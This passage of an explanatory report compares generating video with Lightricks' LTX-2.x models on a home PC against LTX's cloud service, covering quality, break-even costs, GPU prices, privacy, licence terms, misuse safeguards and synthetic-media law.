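| Picture quality | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Cleanness of the sound | 6.8 to 7.1 | 6.7 to 7.0 |
| Correct speech | 87.1 to 86.7 | 0.89 to 0.89 |

LTX-2.3 fixed much of the lip-sync problem and had the lowest lip-sync error of the 12 systems that Zhou and colleagues tested. It also doubled the score for writing, but faces and speech didn't improve. LTX-2.5 made faces more consistent and pictures better, but its lip sync got worse again. LTX-2.3 may therefore be the better choice for a single person talking to the camera.

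The votes also show that LTX-2.3 improved mainly in sound. In the text rankings from May, LTX-2.3 Fast is 47 points above LTX-2 Fast when voters can hear the clips, but 5 points below it when they can't. In the current text ranking, LTX-2.5 is 53 to 103 points above LTX-2.3, so voters seem to care more about its better pictures than its weaker lip sync.

Comparisons between versions should use each version's own workflow. The RTX 3060 owner who made the concert video ran old LTX-2.3 workflows in LTX-2.5 and called the results "practically unusable", especially for talking characters driven by a separate audio file.

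## Cost, privacy and control compared with a cloud service

Someone who owns a suitable graphics card pays only for electricity when generating a clip at home. LTX's online service needs no card but charges for every second of video. This formula gives the number of clips after which a card has paid for itself:

$$N = \frac{H}{p - e}$$

$H$ is the price of the hardware, $p$ is what the service charges for one clip, and $e$ is the cost of the electricity to make the same clip at home.

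### What the service charges

LTX's *Pricing* page lists these prices per second of video made from text or a picture:

| Model | 720p | 1080p | 1440p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 Fast | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.24 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | $0.09 | $0.13 | $0.19 | $0.30 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | $0.12 | $0.17 | $0.25 | $0.39 |

Fast is the closest match for a home PC because LTX Desktop also uses LTX-2.5 Fast by default when it generates locally. Five seconds at 1080p cost $0.65 with LTX-2.5 Fast and $0.30 with LTX-2.3 Fast. The LTX-2.3 Fast price had risen by half, from $0.04 a second at 1080p on an earlier LTX price list to $0.06.

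Electricity adds little to the cost of a run. If a PC with an RTX 5090 draws 750 watts, Hippotes' 61-second run at 1080p used about 0.013 kilowatt-hours, or a quarter of a cent at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. codeshrew's 198-second run on an RTX 3090 would have cost about half a cent at 500 watts. The calculations below use half a cent for every card.

### What the hardware costs

Card prices rose steeply in 2026:

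| Card | VRAM | List price | Best US price in August | Latest price found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $569 | about $780 (August) |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,256 | $2,000 (29 October) |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,288 | $6,599 (15 November) |

The list and August prices come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). The latest prices come from PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5060 Ti 16GB подорожала до $780*, Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

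The two August prices for the RTX 5060 Ti differ by 37%, possibly because prices rose during the month. HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* reported increases of up to 41% that month, with the largest for this card. The card probably costs more now, because TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found on 2 November that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months.

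According to Windows Central (2026), a shortage of memory chips made VRAM so expensive that in July NVIDIA raised the price of the parts it sells to card makers. Windows Central also found a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,390, less than the price of the card alone. Anyone without a suitable PC may therefore save money by checking the price of complete machines before buying a card.

The price of system memory has risen even faster. MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker* gives a median price of $184 for 64 GB in 2025 and $1,245 in October 2026, almost seven times as much. A faster Kingston kit cost $1,339, according to MemRadar's *Kingston FURY Beast RGB 64GB DDR5 6400MHz*. Weight streaming replaces expensive VRAM with system memory that used to be cheap, but 64 GB now costs more than the RTX 5060 Ti did in August. The two together still cost less than a third as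 much as an RTX 5090.

### How many clips it takes

This table gives the number of five-second 1080p clips needed to recover each purchase:

| Purchase | Price | Compared with LTX-2.5 Fast | Compared with LTX-2.3 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $780 | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| RTX 5080 | $2,000 | 3,100 | 6,800 |
| RTX 5090 | $6,599 | 10,200 | 22,400 |
| 64 GB of system memory | $1,245 | 1,900 | 4,200 |
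| RTX 5060 Ti and 64 GB of system memory | $2,025 | 3,100 | 6,900 |

At its list price, the RTX 5090 would have paid for itself after 3,100 clips instead of 10,200.

The table counts every generated clip, including the ones the user throws away. The service charges for those too. LTX's *How does API billing work?* explains that each generation reduces a prepaid balance based on the video's length. One user quoted earlier often needed 10 to 15 attempts to get a scene right. At 12 attempts, a finished five-second clip costs $7.80 with LTX-2.5 Fast and about 6 cents at home. At that rate, the RTX 5090 pays for itself after about 850 finished clips, and the RTX 5060 Ti after about 100.

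How long that takes depends on how much the person uses it. In the next table, the occasional user finishes four clips a month and the daily user finishes four a day, and each clip takes 12 attempts. With LTX-2.5 Fast, they would pay $31 and $936 a month respectively.

| Purchase | Occasional user | Daily user |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 2 years | 25 days |
| RTX 5060 Ti and 64 GB of system memory | 5½ years | 2 months |
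| RTX 5080 | 5½ years | 2 months |
| RTX 5090 | 18 years | 7 months |

All these periods are a little more than twice as long if the comparison is with LTX-2.3 Fast. Reselling the card later would shorten them, because $H$ is then the purchase price minus the resale price.

Someone who already owns the card saves about 64 cents on every attempt. If they have to buy 64 GB of system memory first, the memory pays for itself in about six weeks of daily use or a little over three years of occasional use.

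LTX puts the break-even point for LTX Desktop at 5 to 10 videos a month, which is far too low for anyone who has to buy a card. Ten 20-second videos at 1080p cost $8 with LTX-2.3 Fast on the earlier price list. A buyer saving $8 a month would need more than 20 years to recover even the RTX 5090's list price, and still almost two years with 12 attempts per video.

The same guide puts the cost of local generation at a fifth to a tenth of the online price once the user has paid for the hardware. Electricity alone costs about a fortieth of the earlier price for LTX-2.3 Fast. The guide's range may have come from a different comparison. GamesBeat's *LTX launches AI model capable of generating 4K-quality creative videos* gives the same range for LTX-2.3's computing cost compared with "leading models", not for home use compared with LTX's own service.

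### Waiting time and quality

The online service is also faster. Runpod reports LTX's own measurement of 23.7 seconds for a ten-second 1080p clip from LTX-2.5, including the time to send the request and fetch the result. The RTX 5090 took 61 seconds to generate a five-second clip with LTX-2.3.

For someone who sits and waits, the formula needs another term:

$$N = \frac{H}{p - e - w\,\Delta t}$$

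Here $w$ is the value of the user's time and $\Delta t$ is the extra wait per clip. Suppose the service also takes 23.7 seconds to generate a five-second clip, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. The RTX 5090's extra 37 seconds then cost 21 cents, and its break-even point rises from 10,200 clips to about 15,000. On an RTX 3090, the extra wait costs 97 cents, more than the service charges for the clip. At that hourly rate, a card that needs more than about 140 seconds per clip never pays for itself.

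A user who queues 50 clips overnight loses no working time, so even a slow card can save money. Waiting wastes the most time while someone is still working out a prompt, because each attempt depends on the last one.

LTX-2.5 Pro costs 31% more than LTX-2.5 Fast at 1080p, but voters on Artificial Analysis scored the two within a point of each other. Most users would therefore lose little by comparing their PC with Fast alone.

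The 4K option matters more because five seconds of 4K cost $1.50 with LTX-2.5 Fast, and at that price the RTX 5090 breaks even after only 4,400 clips. But NVIDIA's pipeline upscales a 720p or 1080p clip to 4K, so the home user's file has less generated detail than a clip generated in 4K. LTX also sells upscaling to 4K for $0.30 a second. Generating at 1080p and then upscaling online costs $0.43 a second, which is more than generating directly in 4K.

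### Renting a GPU

Users can also rent a data-centre GPU by the hour and run the downloadable weights on it. For LTX-2.5 in ComfyUI, Runpod recommends at least an L40S with 48 GB of VRAM. It also suggests 100 GB of network storage, which keeps the files after the user shuts the machine down.

If a rented card were as fast as an RTX 5090 and cost $3 an hour, it would make 59 five-second clips an hour at about 5 cents each, compared with 65 cents for LTX-2.5 Fast. The price of an RTX 5090 would pay for about 2,200 hours of rental. The daily user in the table needs about 50 minutes of computing a day, so the rental fees would take more than seven years to reach the price of the card. Set-up and idle time add to the rental bill, but renting is probably still cheaper than buying an RTX 5090 solely for LTX, though an owner can also use the card for games.

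Runpod advertises that the user's footage "never touches a third-party API". The footage still goes to a computer that belongs to someone else.

### What stays on the machine

Lightricks and LTX have promoted privacy as a main reason to generate locally. Whether data leaves the machine in LTX Desktop depends on the settings, though in March GamesBeat repeated the claim that there was "no data leaving your machine".

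LTX confirms that the app can generate video offline once it has downloaded the weights and the user has downloaded the Local Text Encoder in the settings. The user can instead process prompts online, which is free and faster, and LTX recommends this even on PCs that generate video locally.

| Feature | What leaves the computer | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Local generation with the Local Text Encoder | Nothing | Nobody |
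| Local generation with online prompt processing | The prompt | LTX |
| Generation in API mode | The prompt and any pictures, video or sound used | LTX |
| Creating still pictures in API mode | The image request | fal.ai, an AI hosting company |
| AI prompt suggestions | The prompt's context and possibly frames | Google |
| Analytics | Anonymous records of how the app is used | LTX |

The last two rows are optional, but analytics are on by default. LTX's *Telemetry* document states that the app doesn't collect prompts, generated content or file paths. Users can switch analytics off in the settings, and LTX Desktop 1.3.0 also offers the choice during set-up. LTX's older set-up guide said "No telemetry", which is wrong unless the user opts out. The app's code is public, and all the analytics code is in one file, so a programmer can check what the app sends.

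That guide also describes an automatic switch to the online service when a job is too large for the PC. Other LTX pages instead describe a setting that the user has to turn on, and online models have "(API)" after their names. The online features need API keys, so anyone with confidential footage can prevent jobs from being sent online by not entering any.

Some ComfyUI nodes send jobs to a company's servers. Users can quickly check whether a workflow relies on them by unplugging the network cable and generating a clip. If it still generates, the workflow doesn't depend on an online service, though an add-on could send data when the connection returns.

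Downloading LTX-2.5 is less private than running it locally, because a user may have to sign in to Hugging Face and accept the licence there.

### A version that nobody can withdraw

LTX-2 was available as an online service for less than ten months. On 15 July 2026, LTX began using LTX-2.3 to handle requests for LTX-2, at the old price, and scheduled LTX-2's removal for 15 August. A studio halfway through a series could therefore have received different-looking clips from unchanged requests in July, then error messages in August. If the studio had saved the January checkpoint to its own disk, it could have kept using that checkpoint to finish the series.

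The cloud service's API and prices also change. LTX announced on 7 September that it would retire its first set of API endpoints for video requests, and by 28 October they no longer worked, so customers had about seven weeks to change their software. From January 2027, the price of converting ordinary video to HDR will double, to $0.40 a second at 1080p.

Keeping the same checkpoint doesn't guarantee the same results, because new versions of ComfyUI, its add-on nodes, PyTorch or the graphics driver can also change how a workflow runs. LTX Desktop checks for updates and installs them when the user closes it. Someone who needs repeatable results should keep a copy of the whole working set-up, including the installers, and update a separate copy first.

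### Training and changing the model

Users who have the weights locally can also train the model on material they don't want to upload. Lightricks' code includes tools for training LoRAs and for fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights.

A home PC will struggle with both full fine-tuning and LoRA training. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program stores each weight's gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and running averages as well as the weight itself. For 19 billion weights, that is about 300 GB, before any memory for the training clips. LoRA training adjusts far fewer numbers, but it still needs the original model, which in BF16 is too large for the memory of any GeForce card. An RTX 5090 might be able to train a LoRA with an 8-bit model and small clips.

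Runpod lists LTX-2.5 fine-tuning in its category for cards with 141 GB of memory or more. Most home users would have to rent such a card and copy their private training material to the rented machine. They can then download the finished LoRA and use it offline. A LoRA made for the January model may need retraining for LTX-2.3, which has a new VAE and therefore works on different latents.

A ComfyUI user can replace the upscaler, try another sampler or add NVIDIA's 4K step without retraining the model, while a customer of the online service can change only the settings that LTX offers. But LTX also adds tools to the service that save customers from building such workflows. A tool added in November separates a person from the background, and one added in December blends a new object into a shot.

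### Setting it up and keeping it working

Home users have to do the work that LTX's engineers do for online customers, and many details can go wrong. With LTX-2.5, for example, users who download the files with Hugging Face's command-line tool need an access token with the right permission. The model's text encoder also has to be LTX's own version of Gemma 4, because the software rejects Google's standard one.

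Even the official instructions may not match what is on the screen. In *LTX-2.5 integration with ComfyUI instructions have errors*, DTSTark reported that the instructions told users to press a "Download All" button that was missing from the desktop version of ComfyUI. LTX Desktop is simpler to install, but it may fail to start. LTX's help page for Windows suggests running it as administrator if that happens, and links to a separate page for the error "Python backend exited with code 1".

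LTX runs a help centre and a Discord server, while ComfyUI users mostly depend on forums and the volunteers who write add-on nodes. At the earlier rate of $20 an hour, five hours of troubleshooting cost $100, the price of about 150 clips from LTX-2.5 Fast, or more than three months of generation for the occasional user.

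## Licence terms and safeguards when the model runs at home

Anyone who downloads LTX-2's weights accepts Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026). The licence lets most home users run the model for free, even for paid work, but limits what they may do with the model and the clips they make with it.

### Who has to pay

People and companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue pay nothing to use LTX-2, no matter how many clips they make or how many users they have. The revenue limit applies to the whole business, including parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. A five-person studio with $1 million in revenue therefore needs a paid licence if it belongs to a large media group.

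Lightricks has changed how much of a company an owner must hold for the two to count as one group. The threshold is more than 50% in ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the *LTX-2 Community License Agreement 2026*. Lightricks' *Update LICENSE* lowered it to 50% or more, so a joint venture half owned by a large company now counts as part of that company's group. Both versions are dated 5 January 2026, so users can't tell them apart by date.

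A large company that uses the model commercially without paying owes the normal fee plus damages of twice that fee. For a $20,000 fee, the total is $60,000.

The January text is unclear about large organisations that don't use the model commercially. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, HS. Choi, from a Japanese university, asked whether the limit applied to the university's whole budget. The LTX team replied that non-commercial research there was free whatever the budget, but that the university would need a paid licence if the work later earned money, even indirectly, or moved into production.

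The online service has no revenue limit, according to LTX. A company with $12 million in revenue can buy a clip from the service at the usual price, but needs a separate agreement to generate the same clip on its own RTX card. Small companies also need one if they resell the model or build a product that competes with Lightricks' own.

### What users may do with their clips

Lightricks claims no rights in the clips users generate and holds users responsible for them. Its licence prohibits 20 uses of the model and its output. Most concern serious harm, such as exploiting children, harassing people or impersonating someone without consent. Others cover whole fields, including medical advice and military work.

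Almost everyone who publishes a clip must state clearly that a machine generated it, even if the clip shows only a cartoon fox.

Users must also follow LTX's separate *Content and Acceptable Use Policy*, which LTX can change. The policy applies to everything people make with LTX models, on any interface, and bans "violent or graphic content". A director who generates a bloody scene for a horror film at home may therefore break the licence even if the scene is legal.

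### Duties on people who share modified versions

The licence lets users share the model, change it, or run it as an online service for others. Anyone who passes on a modified version must:

- include the full licence and keep the copyright notices
- state prominently which files they changed
- make the usage restrictions binding on the people who receive it.

These duties cover fine-tuned and adapted weights, which would include LoRAs and the home-made NVFP4 files described earlier. They also cover a new model trained on LTX-2's output to perform like LTX-2.

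People who share modified versions can easily choose the wrong licence. In *How is this MIT licensed?*, the user BallisticAI asked how Scenema AI could release an audio model extracted from LTX-2.3 under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions. Scenema AI agreed this was a mistake, kept the MIT licence for its own code and put the checkpoints under Lightricks' licence.

### Can Lightricks take the model back?

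A studio can lose the legal right to use the January checkpoint even after saving a copy. If a user breaks any term of the licence, Lightricks can end it by written notice, and the user must then stop using the model and delete every copy. The licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone on the grounds that LTX-2 or its output infringes the user's own rights.

Lightricks reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks the licence terms. This right has little practical effect on an offline PC, because a checkpoint can't receive commands. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and they use older versions at their own risk.

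Earlier terms were more generous on this point. Lightricks released a silent video model under its *LTX Video 2B 0.9.5 Open RAIL-M License* (2025). The standard Open RAIL-M text grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, although it also bans harmful uses.

### What changed in August 2026

LTX-2.5 has a new licence, the LTX-2.x Community License, dated 11 August 2026, which keeps the $10 million limit. According to *LTX-2.5 render subset*, companies above that limit now need a paid agreement "for any commercial use", which makes the position of universities clearer. The same page describes a new duty on watermarking and provenance (a record of where a file came from), which passes to anyone who receives the weights.

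According to the LTX-2.5 model card, transferring a fine-tuned version "may require a paid license", whereas the January terms let small users share theirs for free. Downloading the model from the official page also requires giving LTX contact details and agreeing to receive advertising.

LTX nevertheless describes the new licensing as "more permissive", because the model depends on fewer restrictive third-party products. LTX doesn't name these products, but the text encoder is probably one. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms, with a list of prohibited uses, and Gemma 4 under the much freer Apache 2.0 licence.

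### Other licences in the same workflow

A home user often combines products from several companies, each with its own licence:

| Part | Licence | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 weights | LTX-2 Community License | Free below $10 million in revenue, with prohibited uses |
| LTX-2.5 weights | LTX-2.x Community License | The same limit, plus the watermarking duty |
| LTX Desktop's code | Apache 2.0 | Anyone can use, change and sell it |
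| Gemma 3, the text encoder in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 | Google's Gemma terms | Commercial use allowed, with prohibited uses |
| FLUX.1 Depth, the picture model in NVIDIA's pipeline | Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence | Commercial use of the model needs a separate agreement |

A developer can sell a modified version of LTX Desktop's code, but can't relicense the weights under Apache 2.0. A small advertising studio that can use LTX-2 for free still needs either a commercial licence for FLUX.1 or another source of still images before it uses NVIDIA's full pipeline for a client.

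### Is it open source?

Lightricks announced LTX-2 as an open-source release, and GamesBeat repeated the term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against groups of users or fields of work. The January licence does both, since it requires larger companies to pay and bans military use. ScanCode LicenseDB classes it as "Proprietary Free", meaning the owner sets restrictions but charges nothing.

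Training data is another point of dispute. The OSI's definition for AI, published in 2024, requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. HaCohen and colleagues report only that they chose clips with informative sound from the dataset behind the earlier LTX-Video. The European Open Source AI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, found no datasheet for that earlier model either. (A datasheet describes what is in a dataset and how its makers collected it.)

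LTX calls the model "fully inspectable and adaptable". Users can examine and change the weights, which they can't do with Veo, but they can't examine the training data. LTX's description of LTX-2 in another post, "an open-weights model with commercial licensing", is more accurate.

### Where someone can stop misuse

An online provider handles every request and can step in at several points. With downloaded weights, most of those points disappear:

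| Point | Online service | Weights on a home PC |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer chooses the data | The same, but users can train the model further |
| Prompt and input pictures | The provider can refuse the request | Nobody else sees them |
| Finished clip | The provider can check and mark it | The user decides |
| Repeated abuse | The provider can close the account | Lightricks can end the licence, if it finds out |
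| Sharing of clips and LoRAs | Websites can remove them | The same |

LTX uses several of these controls online. LTX's *Why was my generation blocked?* explains that the company checks content against its policy and may block a request. Blocked requests cost nothing. A prompt blocked on one model may work on another, because their rules differ. LTX (2026) also forbids business customers from disabling safety measures and can audit them. Lightricks' *LTX-2 API Credit Terms* allow the company to investigate suspicious activity and close accounts.

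A provider's filter may miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. If the provider discovers a gap, it can correct the filter for every customer at once, but Lightricks can't change the copies of LTX-2 that people have already downloaded.

### What Lightricks did for the open weights

HaCohen and colleagues write that lifelike AI-generated video "carries potential for misuse, including the creation of deceptive or manipulative content". They call for users to disclose that a clip is synthetic and to follow safety guidelines, and they describe methods for verifying and tracing clips as "future work". The paper describes no safety filter, watermark or test of harmful output. The licence bans users from disabling safety features in LTX-2, but the paper doesn't identify any.

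LTX warns in its model card for LTX-2.5 that the model may produce "inappropriate or offensive" content and amplify social biases. It also reports a "more filtered" training dataset for this version but doesn't explain what it filtered out. Developers often filter for picture quality alone, so this is weak evidence of a safety measure.

Shutterstock, a stock-media company, has licensed video to Lightricks for training. That helps with copyright, but a model trained on licensed clips of real people can still learn to generate realistic people.

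The watermarking duty in the August licence is the clearest new safeguard. But it depends on users to add the watermark, and someone who intends to deceive people has little reason to do so.

### Evidence of misuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% were in the most severe category under British law. The charity reported in July 2025 that offenders appeared to have made realistic videos by fine-tuning freely available models.

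Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants (LoRAs and similar add-ons) for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The variants were for image models, but LTX-2 users can also train LoRAs of a person's likeness.

Neither source links any abuse to LTX-2. The foundation's 2025 count covers a period before Lightricks released the weights in January 2026, and *Deepfakes on Demand* also came out before then. Both show that people abuse open models in this way, but not how often they have done so with LTX-2.

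Distribution sites can make such files harder to find. Civitai, which hosted most of the variants in *Deepfakes on Demand*, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Legal duties on synthetic video

Lightricks' rule that users must label their clips overlaps with European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and sets different duties for makers and users:

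- **Companies that supply a video generator** must make it mark its output so that software can recognise the clip as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible.
- **People who use a generator professionally** must disclose deepfakes, meaning clips that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. For clearly artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil the viewing is enough. Purely personal use is exempt.

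The Act's exemption for open-source AI doesn't extend to Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 are old enough to qualify, but LTX-2.5 came out on 11 August, after the cutoff. Lightricks' new licence has the same date, so the company may have added the watermarking duty because of Article 50.

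It is less clear who has to add the mark when a user loads the weights into ComfyUI. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, and weights need software to run. Lightricks supplies a complete system in LTX Desktop, but a ComfyUI workflow may combine parts from many people.

Since 19 May 2025, the US Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

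The Act doesn't require Lightricks to build a filter or a watermark into the weights. It applies once someone publishes a clip or threatens to. Other laws in many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, even if nobody shares them.

### The case for open weights, and the reply

LTX's main argument for open weights is that they help research. Open weights let Zhou and colleagues test LTX-2's lip sync and physics on their own machines, and let rockerBOO find out which layers Lightricks had left in 16 bits. Local users also keep confidential footage private and depend less on the provider, which can retire a model with 30 days' notice under LTX's API agreement.

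Critics of open weights reply that a release can't be undone. Researchers could test a model under supervised access, and a company could offer customers long-term support for old versions, without giving the weights to people who want to abuse them. But supervised access wouldn't let users work offline, and the provider would still decide who gets access.

Supporters also point out that refusing to release one model achieves little when others are available. This argument is fairly strong for LTX-2.5, since MiniMax H3 is also downloadable and ranks higher. It was weaker for LTX-2 in January, when few open models could generate a talking person with matching sound, which a convincing impersonation needs.

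Lightricks could keep the weights open and still reduce the risk by removing harmful material from the training data and publishing tests of what the finished model can produce. Without such tests, outsiders can't judge how much protection the "more filtered" dataset provides. Users could still undo some of the filtering's effect with further training, but they would need suitable data and hardware.
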